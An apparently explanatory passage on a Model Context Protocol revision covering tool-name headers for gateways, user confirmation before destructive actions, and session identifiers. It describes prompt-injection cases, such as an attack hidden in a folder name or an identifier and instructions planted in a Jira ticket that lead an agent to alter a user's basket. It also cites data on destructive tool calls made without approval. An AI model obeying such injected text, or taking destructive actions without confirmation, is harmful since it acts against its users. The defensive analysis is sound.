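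The revision was mainly about running servers at scale. According to the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), each request to a remote server must now carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway (a checkpoint between clients and servers) can therefore block a tool without reading the whole message. This wouldn't stop an injection, because the header contains `list_folder` whether the folder name is `photos` or contains an attack. Local servers launched over stdio don't have these headers.

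The revision also makes it easier for a server to pause a call and request confirmation from the user. The database company Supabase plans to use this before queries that would delete data. The change may have little effect elsewhere soon. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every application could relay these requests, the share of destructive pairs without approval would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because most servers never request confirmation.

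MCP no longer has sessions, which creates new work for developers. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. Kale warns that an attacker could plant such an identifier in a Jira ticket. The guidance says servers with logins must not accept an identifier as proof of who is calling, and recommends tying each identifier to a user. Tying them to users stops a stranger from using a customer's basket, but it doesn't stop a ticket containing injected instructions from leading the customer's own agent to change it.
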